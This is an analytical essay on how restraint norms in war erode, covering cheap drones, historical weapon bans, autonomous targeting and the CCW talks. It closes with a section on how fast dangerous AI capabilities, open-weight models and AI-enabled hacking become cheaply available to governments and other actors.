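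By the four tests of norm erosion, these killings look worse than much of what cheap drones have done. They are frequent, the government advertises and defends them, and in 2025 the Senate twice voted down resolutions that would have limited the president's authority. Foreign criticism suggests that the norm survives elsewhere, so the erosion may be confined to one government. But it is easy to see there, because the country previously responded to the same smugglers by arresting them.

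The United States has been able to sink speedboats from the air for generations, and its weapons did not suddenly become cheaper in 2025. Its policy changed when the government extended to smugglers the kind of argument that earlier administrations had made about al-Qaeda. Keating's firewall doesn't protect smugglers any more than it protected militants.

### The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons

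In 1849 Austrian forces besieging Venice launched paper balloons carrying explosives. The balloons did little damage, and some drifted back and exploded over the Austrians. Fifty years later, at a peace conference in The Hague, governments agreed not to drop explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1)* lasted five years and applied only to wars between countries that had accepted it. If a country that had not accepted it joined such a war, the ban lapsed for everyone.

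Colonel Ted Richard, a US military lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) that delegates generally thought the weapon inhumane and of no great military use. William Crozier, an American delegate, reported that bombs from a drifting balloon might hit people with no connection to the fighting, which would not help the attacker. Historians disagree about whether Crozier wanted a permanent ban, but he expected balloons to improve and proposed the five-year limit.

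By the second Hague conference, in 1907, airships could steer and aeroplanes were developing fast. The great powers that couldn't yet bomb from the air were the most willing to renew the ban on it. Britain and the United States, which had almost no military aircraft, accepted the renewal, as did enough other governments to make 27 out of 44. France, the leading air power, opposed the renewal and stayed out. Germany, which had a large fleet of airships, and Russia, which was building one, also stayed out, as did Italy and Japan.

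France proposed a different rule, which survives. An existing article forbade armies to bombard undefended towns, and the conference added the words "by any means whatsoever". The rule regulated the target rather than the machine, as humanitarian law now does with drones.

Italy bombed positions near Tripoli from an aeroplane in 1911 without breaking any promise, since the 1899 ban on bombing from the air had expired and Italy had not accepted the 1907 renewal. The renewal was supposed to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force. In the First World War, German air raids killed at least 1,284 people in Britain. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the 1907 declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". This was legally correct because the Axis powers were not parties, but by then hardly anyone regarded the ban as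 a restraint.

Governments agreed to ban bombing from the air when balloons were the only aircraft they had, and lost interest in the ban once airships and bombers worked. A balloon was cheap compared with an airship or a fleet of bombers, so restraint weakened as the weapons became more expensive, which is the opposite of what we would expect if low prices were the cause.

Cheap electronics have since made the balloon useful again. Ukraine has sent balloons with satellite-navigation triggers into Russia, some carrying explosives and others carrying attack drones as far as Moscow. Neither country is bound by the old declaration. The United States is still formally bound, and Richard wants it to withdraw so that it can use such weapons without being accused of breaking its word. If it withdrew, lower prices would have helped end a restraint, though one that had been nearly worthless for a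 century.

### Chemical weapons

Industry makes chlorine in enormous quantities, mostly for peaceful purposes, and an army can use it as a weapon cheaply. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned making or keeping chemical weapons.

Restraint in using chemical weapons has mostly held since 1925, with terrible exceptions. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas but didn't use them on the battlefield, at least partly because each side expected the other to retaliate in kind. In the 1980s Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians, neither of whom could retaliate with gas, and Syria's government later used sarin and chlorine on its own people. Most governments and armed groups that could have obtained chlorine have never attacked anyone with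 it.

The convention also forbids soldiers to use police irritants such as CS, a type of tear gas, as a method of warfare. A soldier who smells gas cannot know which gas it is, and an army that thinks it is under chemical attack may respond with something deadlier. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using irritants and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. That November the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, reported finding CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench, but did not say who had used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russia's use of chemicals had become common, and that drones were dropping them into trenches to force soldiers into the open, where they could be shot. Russia denies all this and accuses Ukraine of using chemical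 weapons.

If the agencies are right, cheap drones have helped weaken an old norm by giving tear gas, a banned weapon, a new use. Tear gas was just as cheap in 2010. But a soldier can throw a grenade only a few dozen metres, while a quadcopter can drop one into a particular trench several kilometres away.

The evidence for erosion is still mixed. Moscow denies the attacks rather than defending them, and it responds the same way to the killing of civilians in Kherson. The accusations concern irritants and choking agents, not nerve agents such as sarin. A drone could carry nerve agents just as easily, so the price of delivery isn't what keeps them out of such attacks.

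### Anti-personnel mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it. UN estimates from the 1990s put its price at $3 to $30, far less than that of any armed drone. Yet 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997 to ban these mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and membership eventually reached 166. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

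Five members have now left the Mine Ban Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and describes the departures as the largest exit ever from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland followed in early 2026, and Poland left last, on 20 February. All five border Russia and gave its full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason.

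Ukraine, which is already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful, and Canada and the UN also say the treaty doesn't permit it. The UN described signs that Ukraine had used new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently laid by drone. Russia also uses mines, but it never joined the treaty and so isn't breaking it. Researchers at a press conference held by UNIDIR (2025) listed Russia among several recent users, along with Myanmar and Iran.

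The norm has been damaged, but mostly in one region. The countries that left followed the legal procedure for withdrawing and explained their decisions, and many governments criticised them for leaving. Other countries are still joining. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon became the 162nd member in May 2026, according to The Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026).

Casualty figures are a poor guide to how strong the norm is now, because people may be hurt by mines laid decades ago. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. But UN News' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that at least 58 countries and territories are still contaminated, some with explosives from the two world wars.

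Of all these cases, mines come closest to a controlled test of price. Finland and Poland joined the treaty only in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed remote. By the time they left, the threat had changed enormously, while mines cost about the same. A low price surely makes mines attractive to a small country with a long border to defend, but that was equally true in 2012.

### What sorts the cases best

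| Case | Cost of the weapon | What happened to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted killing since 2001 | High | Weakened, first for militants and later for state officials |
| Boat strikes since 2025 | High | One government openly dropped it |
| Balloons, 1899 | Low | Held, though few armies wanted the weapon |
| Airships and aeroplanes from 1907 | High | Collapsed |
| Chemical weapons since 1925 | Low | Mostly held, with serious breaches |
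| Anti-personnel mines since 1997 | Very low | Held among most members, weakening near Russia |

Restraint held up less well with the expensive weapons than with the cheap ones, though this doesn't mean that high prices destroy norms. The cases show that restraint can fail when a weapon is expensive and survive when it is cheap, so a low price is neither necessary nor sufficient for a norm to erode. A low price could still make erosion more likely.

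Military usefulness explains restraint better than price does, including why France wouldn't give up airships and why Finland gave up mines and then wanted them back. But people judge usefulness partly by what armies do. If generals stop using gas, historians can always say that gas was never much good, which makes the explanation hard to disprove.

Stigma has a similar problem as an explanation, because it is almost the same thing as the norm. Saying that gas stayed rare because people found it disgusting comes close to saying that the norm held because it was strong. Still, stigma does explain why Russia denies using a gas that police use on crowds but openly uses explosives that kill far more soldiers. The stigma against landmines, however, did not keep Poland in the treaty banning them.

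Ease of detection does very little to restrain attackers, because being caught matters only to people who fear the consequences. The US government, for example, publishes videos of its own boat strikes. Gas leaves residue that a laboratory can identify, but this has helped investigators more than it has deterred attackers.

The threats that states perceived explain the timing of the mine treaty withdrawals and much of American policy after September 11. But some states have kept restraints under serious threat. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the mine treaty, and the armies of the Second World War did not use gas in battle in Europe, though they faced as great a threat as any in history.

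The gas example suggests that restraint also depends on whether the victim can retaliate. Iraq used gas on people who could not respond with gas. The crews of drug boats can't retaliate against the US Navy, and Keating's society of states gave militants little protection. The drone cases also fit this explanation. Residents of Kherson, merchant sailors and Mexican villagers can't retaliate against their attackers, whereas cartels that bomb villages leave American border agents alone.

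Most of these failures of restraint happened when a weapon seemed useful against an enemy that the attacker feared or despised and that could not retaliate in kind. The boat strikes fit this pattern least well, because sinking speedboats probably does little to reduce the supply of drugs. Price is still part of the explanation, because an army can use a weapon more often if it can afford to buy it in bulk. This effect may be large for short-range drones. A $400 drone and a $40,000 drone with the same camera and warhead would be equally accurate, but no army would routinely send the more expensive one after a man driving home with his vegetables.

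### What else changed when drones became cheap

Small drones became cheap, accurate, long-ranged and easy to buy at roughly the same time, so it is hard to say which of these changes mattered. If a quadcopter with the same live video had cost $10,000 in 2024, the Russian army could still have hunted people along the Dnipro, though on a smaller scale. It could not have done so with $400 quadcopters that had no camera.

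Each drone case has possible explanations other than price. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities when the river became the front line, which put civilians within range, and its Security Council veto protects it from UN sanctions. The Houthis had taken up the war in Gaza as a cause, and their deadliest weapons were Iranian missiles. Mexican gangs were fighting over territory that the state hardly controlled. In all three cases, more filming may also account for part of the apparent increase.

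Six comparisons cannot remove these complications, and the sample is biased towards weapons that a government banned or shocked people with, because historians rarely write about cheap weapons that soldiers used lawfully for decades. Several cases also overlap, since the war in Ukraine has affected mines, irritants and balloons, and two of the three costly failures involve the United States.

The labels in the table are also disputable. The countries with the largest armies never accepted the mine ban, so one could call it a failure from the start. France and Germany never accepted the 1907 declaration, so perhaps they had no norm to abandon. Changing those two entries would remove most of the apparent pattern, although targeted killing would remain a case where restraint weakened without cheap weapons.

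### How to isolate the effect of price

To test whether price was the cause, a researcher would need drone prices to change for some pilots and not for others, for reasons unrelated to how those pilots treat civilians. China's export controls have come close to providing this, because units that depended on the affected Russian sellers presumably felt the 2023 price rises more than units with other sources.

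Suppose a unit carries out 1,000 drone attacks a month and 50 of them hit civilians unlawfully. If its drones double in price, it can afford only 600 attacks. If price affects only the volume of attacks, about 30 will be unlawful, the same 5 percent as before. If cheapness had also made pilots careless about what they hit, they should now save their drones for military targets, and the number of unlawful attacks might drop to 12, or 2 percent. The share could rise if terrorising civilians was the unit's main purpose and it cut its other missions first.

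A second check would be to look at how the same soldiers use other weapons. A drone pilot who has stopped believing that civilians are off limits should also care less about them when directing artillery. If units that receive cheap drones also become more reckless with artillery, the norm is probably weakening. If only their drone attacks change, the drones more likely made a particular crime easier.

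Both checks require a record of lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones. UN monitors do not have one, but armies have much of it. Ukraine must hold a very large archive of strikes, because its drone units have submitted videos confirming their hits to earn points, which they exchange for equipment. But hits that earn points are likely to be lawful, so researchers would also need the recordings that nobody submitted. To get records from the Russian units along the Dnipro, they would probably need a defector, a leak or a court order.

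## Human control over cheap autonomous drones

A court that obtained the drone recordings from the Dnipro could look for the pilot who chose each victim, but if software had chosen the victims, the court would have to decide whether to charge the programmer, the commander or nobody. The expectation that a person decides whom a weapon attacks is a restraint norm that is still developing. Diplomats in Geneva are arguing about how to word it, while the parts for a drone that could choose its own targets are already cheap.

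### Three levels of autonomy

With terminal guidance, a pilot flies the drone by video, picks a target and marks it on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch. The software doesn't have to identify the target. It follows a patch of the image from frame to frame, and this works the same way whether the patch shows a tank or a school bus.

In automatic target recognition, a model trained on labelled images marks tanks, guns or soldiers in live video, and a person then decides whether to attack. Ukraine's defence ministry says its system analyses more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and identifies about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, according to Grosswald's *Britain Gains Access to Ukraine's Battlefield-AI Corpus*. Nobody has audited the 70 percent figure, and it doesn't measure how often the system marks something harmless as a target.

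False alarms matter most where there are many civilians. Suppose a system marks 70 percent of military vehicles as targets and wrongly marks 5 percent of civilian ones. On a road behind the trenches with 900 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, it would mark 630 military vehicles and five civilian ones. In a town with those numbers reversed, it would mark 70 military vehicles and 45 civilian ones, so about two in five of the vehicles it marked would be civilian.

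A drone with independent target selection searches an area and attacks whatever its software classes as a target, without anyone approving each attack. A person still chooses the area, the time and the kinds of object to look for. Jurist cites UN guidance defining autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so the Geneva talks are mainly about this level of autonomy.

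The levels differ more in software than in hardware. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, a small guidance module that fits on an FPV drone. RBC-Ukraine lists its modes as manual tracking, AI targeting and a neural-network mode for armoured vehicles, which presumably involves some recognition. According to UNITED24 Media, the company's published plan has five stages, from terminal guidance to autonomous take-off, landing and swarming. An army that buys drones for terminal guidance may therefore get some of the later abilities through a software update.

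### Why jamming favours autonomy

An FPV pilot sends commands and receives video by radio, and a jammer drowns out those signals. Jammers usually stand near what they protect, so they work better as the drone gets closer to its target. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a drone is 100 metres from a jammer and 10 kilometres from its pilot, and both transmit at equal power over open ground, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's. The drone also has to fly low at the end of its flight, where hills and buildings block the link.

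When a manually flown drone loses its link, the pilot can no longer see where it is going, and the drone usually crashes (DroneXL, 2026). A pilot with a TFL-1 can mark a target from up to a kilometre away, and the drone completes the attack even if the link fails.

Terminal guidance does not help if jamming cuts the video feed before the pilot finds a target. The drone must then navigate and search by itself, so stronger jammers give both armies a reason to automate those tasks too. Ukrainian experts cited by RBC-Ukraine say that Russia is fielding drones with partly autonomous navigation, including the V2U, which has a reported range of 100 kilometres.

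Both armies also counter jamming with fibre-optic drones, which use a cable to keep the pilot in control until impact. These now make up 70 percent of the drones in use in Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). But the cable adds weight and can snag, and every drone still needs a pilot, so an army short of pilots would want autonomy even without jamming.

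### What the modules cost

The Fourth Law's modules sold for around $70 in October 2025, according to DroneXL, and RBC-Ukraine gives a range of $50 to $100. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* explained that a drone that flies only once does not justify an expensive chip, so makers run small models on cheap ones.

In September 2025 the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy announced mass production of an FPV drone with a TFL-1, priced at 18,500 hryvnias. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) converts this to $382, but the exchange rate used elsewhere in the article gives about $448, the figure DroneXL also uses. *FPV at the price of a smartphone* (razomua.media) lists a different model with a thermal camera at 48,000 hryvnias, or about $1,160 at the second rate. The thermal camera apparently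 adds much more to the price than autonomy does.

The Fourth Law says its module raises a drone's cost by 10 percent and makes strikes two to four times as effective. The 10 percent looks low, since a $70 module would add 17.5 percent to the cost of a $400 drone. If one ordinary $400 drone in ten hits its target, each hit costs $4,000. If the module raises that to two to four in ten, each hit costs $1,175 to $2,350. The company has an interest in a high estimate of effectiveness, but the module would pay for itself even if it raised the number of hits only from ten in a hundred to twelve.

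DroneXL reported that Ukrainian factories were fitting the company's modules to tens of thousands of drones a month by July 2026. That month the Ukrainian maker Skyfall and the Swiss-American company Auterion began delivering 50,000 more drones with terminal guidance, which Germany paid for (Rozouvan, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, 2026).

These are large numbers but a small part of Ukraine's supply. President Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones a year is about 830,000 a month, so even 90,000 with The Fourth Law's modules would be 11 percent. The company's chief executive predicted in September 2025 that most front-line drones would have similar guidance within six to nine months. That did not happen unless other suppliers are far bigger, and the National Guard's move to cables may be part of the reason.

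### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which governments add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They last agreed a new protocol in 2003. Their previous review conference, in 2021, also ended without a treaty on autonomous weapons, after Russia and the United States argued for a code of conduct instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

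Government experts finished another three years of talks in September 2026. Their report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the report. Delegates removed references to ethics, weapons design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

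Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. The number of states backing them depends on how support is defined. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of treaty negotiations in September. During the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument, though Jurist describes the same 98 as either supporting one or open to it. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on "an instrument", which can also mean a non-binding text. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea cast the five votes against, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

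The review conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. A clear majority at first backed a Peruvian proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. The table shows how the wording weakened, based mostly on Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate, with a draft protocol by 2028 |
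| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". It also argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons, while the United States wanted voluntary norms. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel among the opponents. The experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

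The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts must now work on a text and have a date, but the opponents kept their veto over its wording and legal status. The objections have not all been about binding law. In February 2026 the United States and China also declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI, as Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reported.

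### Practice before law

In Finnemore and Sikkink's model, norms begin with campaigners who persuade governments. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that norms can also grow out of how armies develop and use weapons. For example, engineers decide what an operator sees on the screen and commanders decide how long the operator has to object. As soldiers repeat a procedure, it becomes normal and comes to seem appropriate, even if it conflicts with principles their governments profess. Diplomats may therefore end up defining human control as whatever armies already do.

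Bode and Huelss later applied this argument to air defence systems, some of which have had automated functions for decades. Crews supervise these systems, but their supervision can be limited. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified two friendly aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

Pilots in Ukraine began flying with the TFL-1 terminal guidance module in March 2025, and the state soon offered drones fitted with it through its procurement platforms. Hubina reports that each confirmed strike using the module earns a unit extra points towards new equipment. Ukraine's government was therefore rewarding units for using the technology long before the Geneva experts finished their report. In practice, human control at this level now means that a pilot marks the target from up to a kilometre away, a distance that no international negotiation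 set.

Drones that select their own targets are a harder test of human control. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a trial from two years earlier. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no video feed or control link, and with software set to attack whatever they found. He said that piloted drones sent afterwards showed the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence that fully autonomous weapons have killed soldiers. Swissinfo reported that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used such weapons.

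A single trial, reported only by the manufacturer, is not enough to set a standard. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated it, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, although UNITED24 Media also says the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons. DroneXL found that Ukraine deliberately has people choose the targets for long-range drones because these drones spend hours over civilian areas. Still, Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that even a disputed report can influence doctrine and procurement, because other armies may start preparing for such weapons before anyone has established the facts.

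In practice, armies have loosened human control over the last kilometre of a drone's flight, but so far humans still mostly choose the target. Bode and Huelss's argument fits both results, since a habit of restraint is also a practice, but this makes it hard to refute. It could be tested if governments agreed a strict rule in 2028, because if armies then changed their equipment to comply, law would have led practice.

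Automatic target recognition could weaken human control without any change in the rules. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that keeping a "human in the loop" is a "nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. His claim is too sweeping, but an army could test whether its own operators defer by inserting a few false targets into the system's suggestions and counting how many they reject. If they approved nearly all the false targets, human approval would be only a formality.

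### The case against new rules

Russia's position that existing law is enough has some merit. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind whoever launches a weapon, regardless of how it finds its target. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol must also review new weapons for legality before using them. Existing law already prohibits releasing drones over an inhabited town if their software cannot tell residents from soldiers.

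With terminal guidance, responsibility is fairly clear under existing law because a named pilot marked the target. More is unsettled when the drone selects its own target, such as how reliable the software must be, how large an area it may search and for how long. Delegates also weakened the claim that existing law suffices when they removed the references to explainability and traceability from the September report, because a prosecutor applying that law would need to know what the drone detected and why it attacked.

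Some people expect autonomy to save civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine that doesn't need to protect itself could hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Software might also identify targets better than a hurried FPV pilot, or block attacks on anything that looks like an ambulance. Terminal guidance should already prevent some accidents, since a drone that reaches its target doesn't crash somewhere else.

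But the claimed gains in accuracy are in hitting targets, not in choosing them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, by a writer who spent time with drone units, reports that autonomous targeting systems struggle to tell fighters from civilians, and that soldiers dress as civilians to escape drones. Disguise makes the problem worse, because training the software to see through it also trains it to treat people in ordinary clothes as possible soldiers.

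Autonomy can also prevent a pilot from calling off a strike. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, long enough for a soldier to raise his hands or a child to walk into view. The duty of precaution would then require the pilot to call off the strike, but that is impossible once the link is lost, which is the situation the module is designed for.

Human control does not guarantee restraint either. The Russian pilots around Kherson often had a clear view of the civilians they attacked. Software that blocked strikes on civilian cars might have saved many of them, but commanders who wanted to empty the riverbank would have been unlikely to install it. The better argument for keeping a person in charge is that investigators can identify that person and that a pilot can refuse an order.

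### How much time is left

A governance window opens when people foresee or first demonstrate a capability, and closes when the capability is too widely available for anyone to control access to it. The window for terminal guidance has closed. The Fourth Law's module costs less than a restaurant dinner for two in many cities, several companies make equivalents, and free software libraries have included object trackers for years. The Fourth Law locks its modules so that Russian forces cannot use captured ones, but the lock does not stop Russian engineers from building their own. Governments can still regulate use, for example by limiting how far from the target a pilot may hand over control.

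A good automatic target recognition system needs a large amount of labelled footage from real battles, which few governments have. In August 2026 Ukraine gave Britain access to its training data, the first time it had done so for another state, according to Grosswald. A government in Ukraine's position could attach conditions to access, including tests for false alarms in towns. Its leverage will shrink as more armies collect their own footage and engineers learn to train usable models on footage both sides have already put online.

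There is still time, though not much, to make it unacceptable for drones to select their own targets before the practice becomes routine. Ukraine forbids it, US policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and hardly any government openly defends the practice. Access is already hard to control because independent target selection uses the same drones, cameras and chips as terminal guidance, and an inspector could not tell from the outside which software a drone was running.

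The Geneva timetable is slow compared with the spread of autonomous drones. The TFL-1 went from its first combat flights to tens of thousands of drones a month in 16 months, while the experts have until the end of 2028 to produce a text. The CCW's last protocol entered into force three years after its text was adopted, and at that pace a new one would bind its first members in late 2031. Supporters could finish sooner and write stricter rules by negotiating outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned landmines, but Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out. Ukraine would then have to decide whether to give up a weapon that Russia had kept.

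## What the drone record suggests about the time available to govern AI

Ukrainian drone makers put terminal guidance into mass production within a year and a half, before governments had agreed on any rule for it. AI models that can break into computer networks are spreading at least as fast. The time available to governments for controlling such an ability depends on whether they want to control the best AI system in the world or any system that reaches a particular level of skill.

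### Frontier and fixed capabilities

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner draws that distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced models can currently do. Only a few companies can build such models, because each generation costs more to train than the last. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid. It may be extremely expensive to reach at first, but the cost then falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Terrorists only need a model that is good enough, so preventing misuse means dealing with fixed capabilities.

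Toner treats the governance window as time to build defences, and calls it an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly forecast what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that ability is widely available. Earlier forecasts and slower spread both lengthen it. Toner thinks the buffer for one capability has already begun, because OpenAI has reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

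Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why old abilities become cheap while the leaders stay ahead. Better chips and algorithms have an access effect, which lets more people train a model to a given standard. Training a program to sort a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also have a performance effect, which raises what every budget can buy, including the largest. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

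A richer company's lead in AI is useful only while extra performance still matters. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer company gains almost nothing by reading them better. If hacking had a similar ceiling, defenders with the best models would gradually lose their advantage over attackers with old ones.

### A formula for the window

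Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability costs C to train, and the cost of matching it divides by f every year. After t years the cost is C/f^t. An actor who can spend B can afford to train such a model once that figure has fallen to B, which takes

t = ln(C/B) / ln(f) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. If a small group can spend $100,000, C/B is 1,000 and its logarithm is about 6.9. Dividing by ln(3), about 1.1, gives 6.3 years, and dividing by ln(10), about 2.3, gives three years.

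| What the actor can spend | Wait if the cost falls threefold a year | Wait if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| $1,000 | 10.5 years | 5 years |

Governments can gain only limited time by making training more expensive, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the cost increase. Doubling the cost delays every actor by the same amount, ln(2)/ln(f), which is between seven and eight months at f = 3 and less than four months at f = 10. China's export controls roughly doubled the price of drone parts for some foreign customers. A similar increase in the cost of AI training would delay actors by well under a year.

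Trends up to 2022 suggest that f for training is about 3.6, which gives a window of 5.4 years for the group with $100,000. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying the two factors gives f. The estimate for algorithms may be wrong for today's language models because it comes from image recognition.

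All of these figures are for the case in which each actor has to train its own model. If a developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, nobody else has to pay C. The window then closes after L years, the time until that release, if L is shorter than the wait in the formula. Any warning time before the first demonstration lengthens the window by the same amount.

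### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2026, L has been a matter of months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares models on a general index of ability. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached the same score. By 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For a fixed capability, L is the 64 days. Ergo's release made no new level of ability openly available on this index, because Kimi had reached a higher score a month earlier.

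Open models seem to trail further in cybersecurity. In October, Barry, who works with the research group Epoch AI, reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, put GLM-5.3 at 160 points, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162), but warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

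The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on short hacking tasks, the model matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it lagged by nearly seven months. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have shrunk. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February in cybersecurity, but overall it matched one from the previous December.

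Public tests may make the lag between closed and open models look too short. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compared results on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not. Closed models can also exist for months inside a company before the public hears of them, so the time between the first private success and an open model matching it is longer than any of these lags. Governments can use that extra time only if the company tells them about the model.

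Even the longest of these lags is short compared with the time governments took to respond to drones. Islamic State was arming shop-bought quadcopters by about 2016, and China restricted exports of small drones in 2023. Mexican cartels had armed drones by 2017, and in 2024 Mexico introduced long prison sentences for using them. If governments take seven years to respond to a dangerous AI capability, anyone will usually be able to download it before they act.

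### What it costs to run a copy

After an open release, a user pays only for running the model, and that cost is falling faster than the training estimates suggest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

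The price of a given AI capability falls fastest at the start. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily in between, the price drops to a tenth in about seven months, compared with 11 months at a constant average rate of 13-fold a year. A drop to a thousandth takes about 2.7 years either way. The average rate therefore overstates the time left before an actor who can almost afford the capability can buy it.

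*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found a much slower decline. Adjusted for quality, prices across the market fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly by half. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models work through problems at greater length and so use more paid computation. Roodman and Bye's figure is the better guide to what an attacker would pay for a given skill, since an attacker can choose the cheapest model. But Zhu is right that users care about finished work, and an attacker also has to pay for failed attempts.

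The few prices available suggest that AI hacking is quickly getting cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, released four months later. At that rate, the price would fall 15-fold in a year, although this estimate rests on one pair of models at list prices. Price already no longer keeps many people from using AI to hack. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

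### Where the comparison with drones holds

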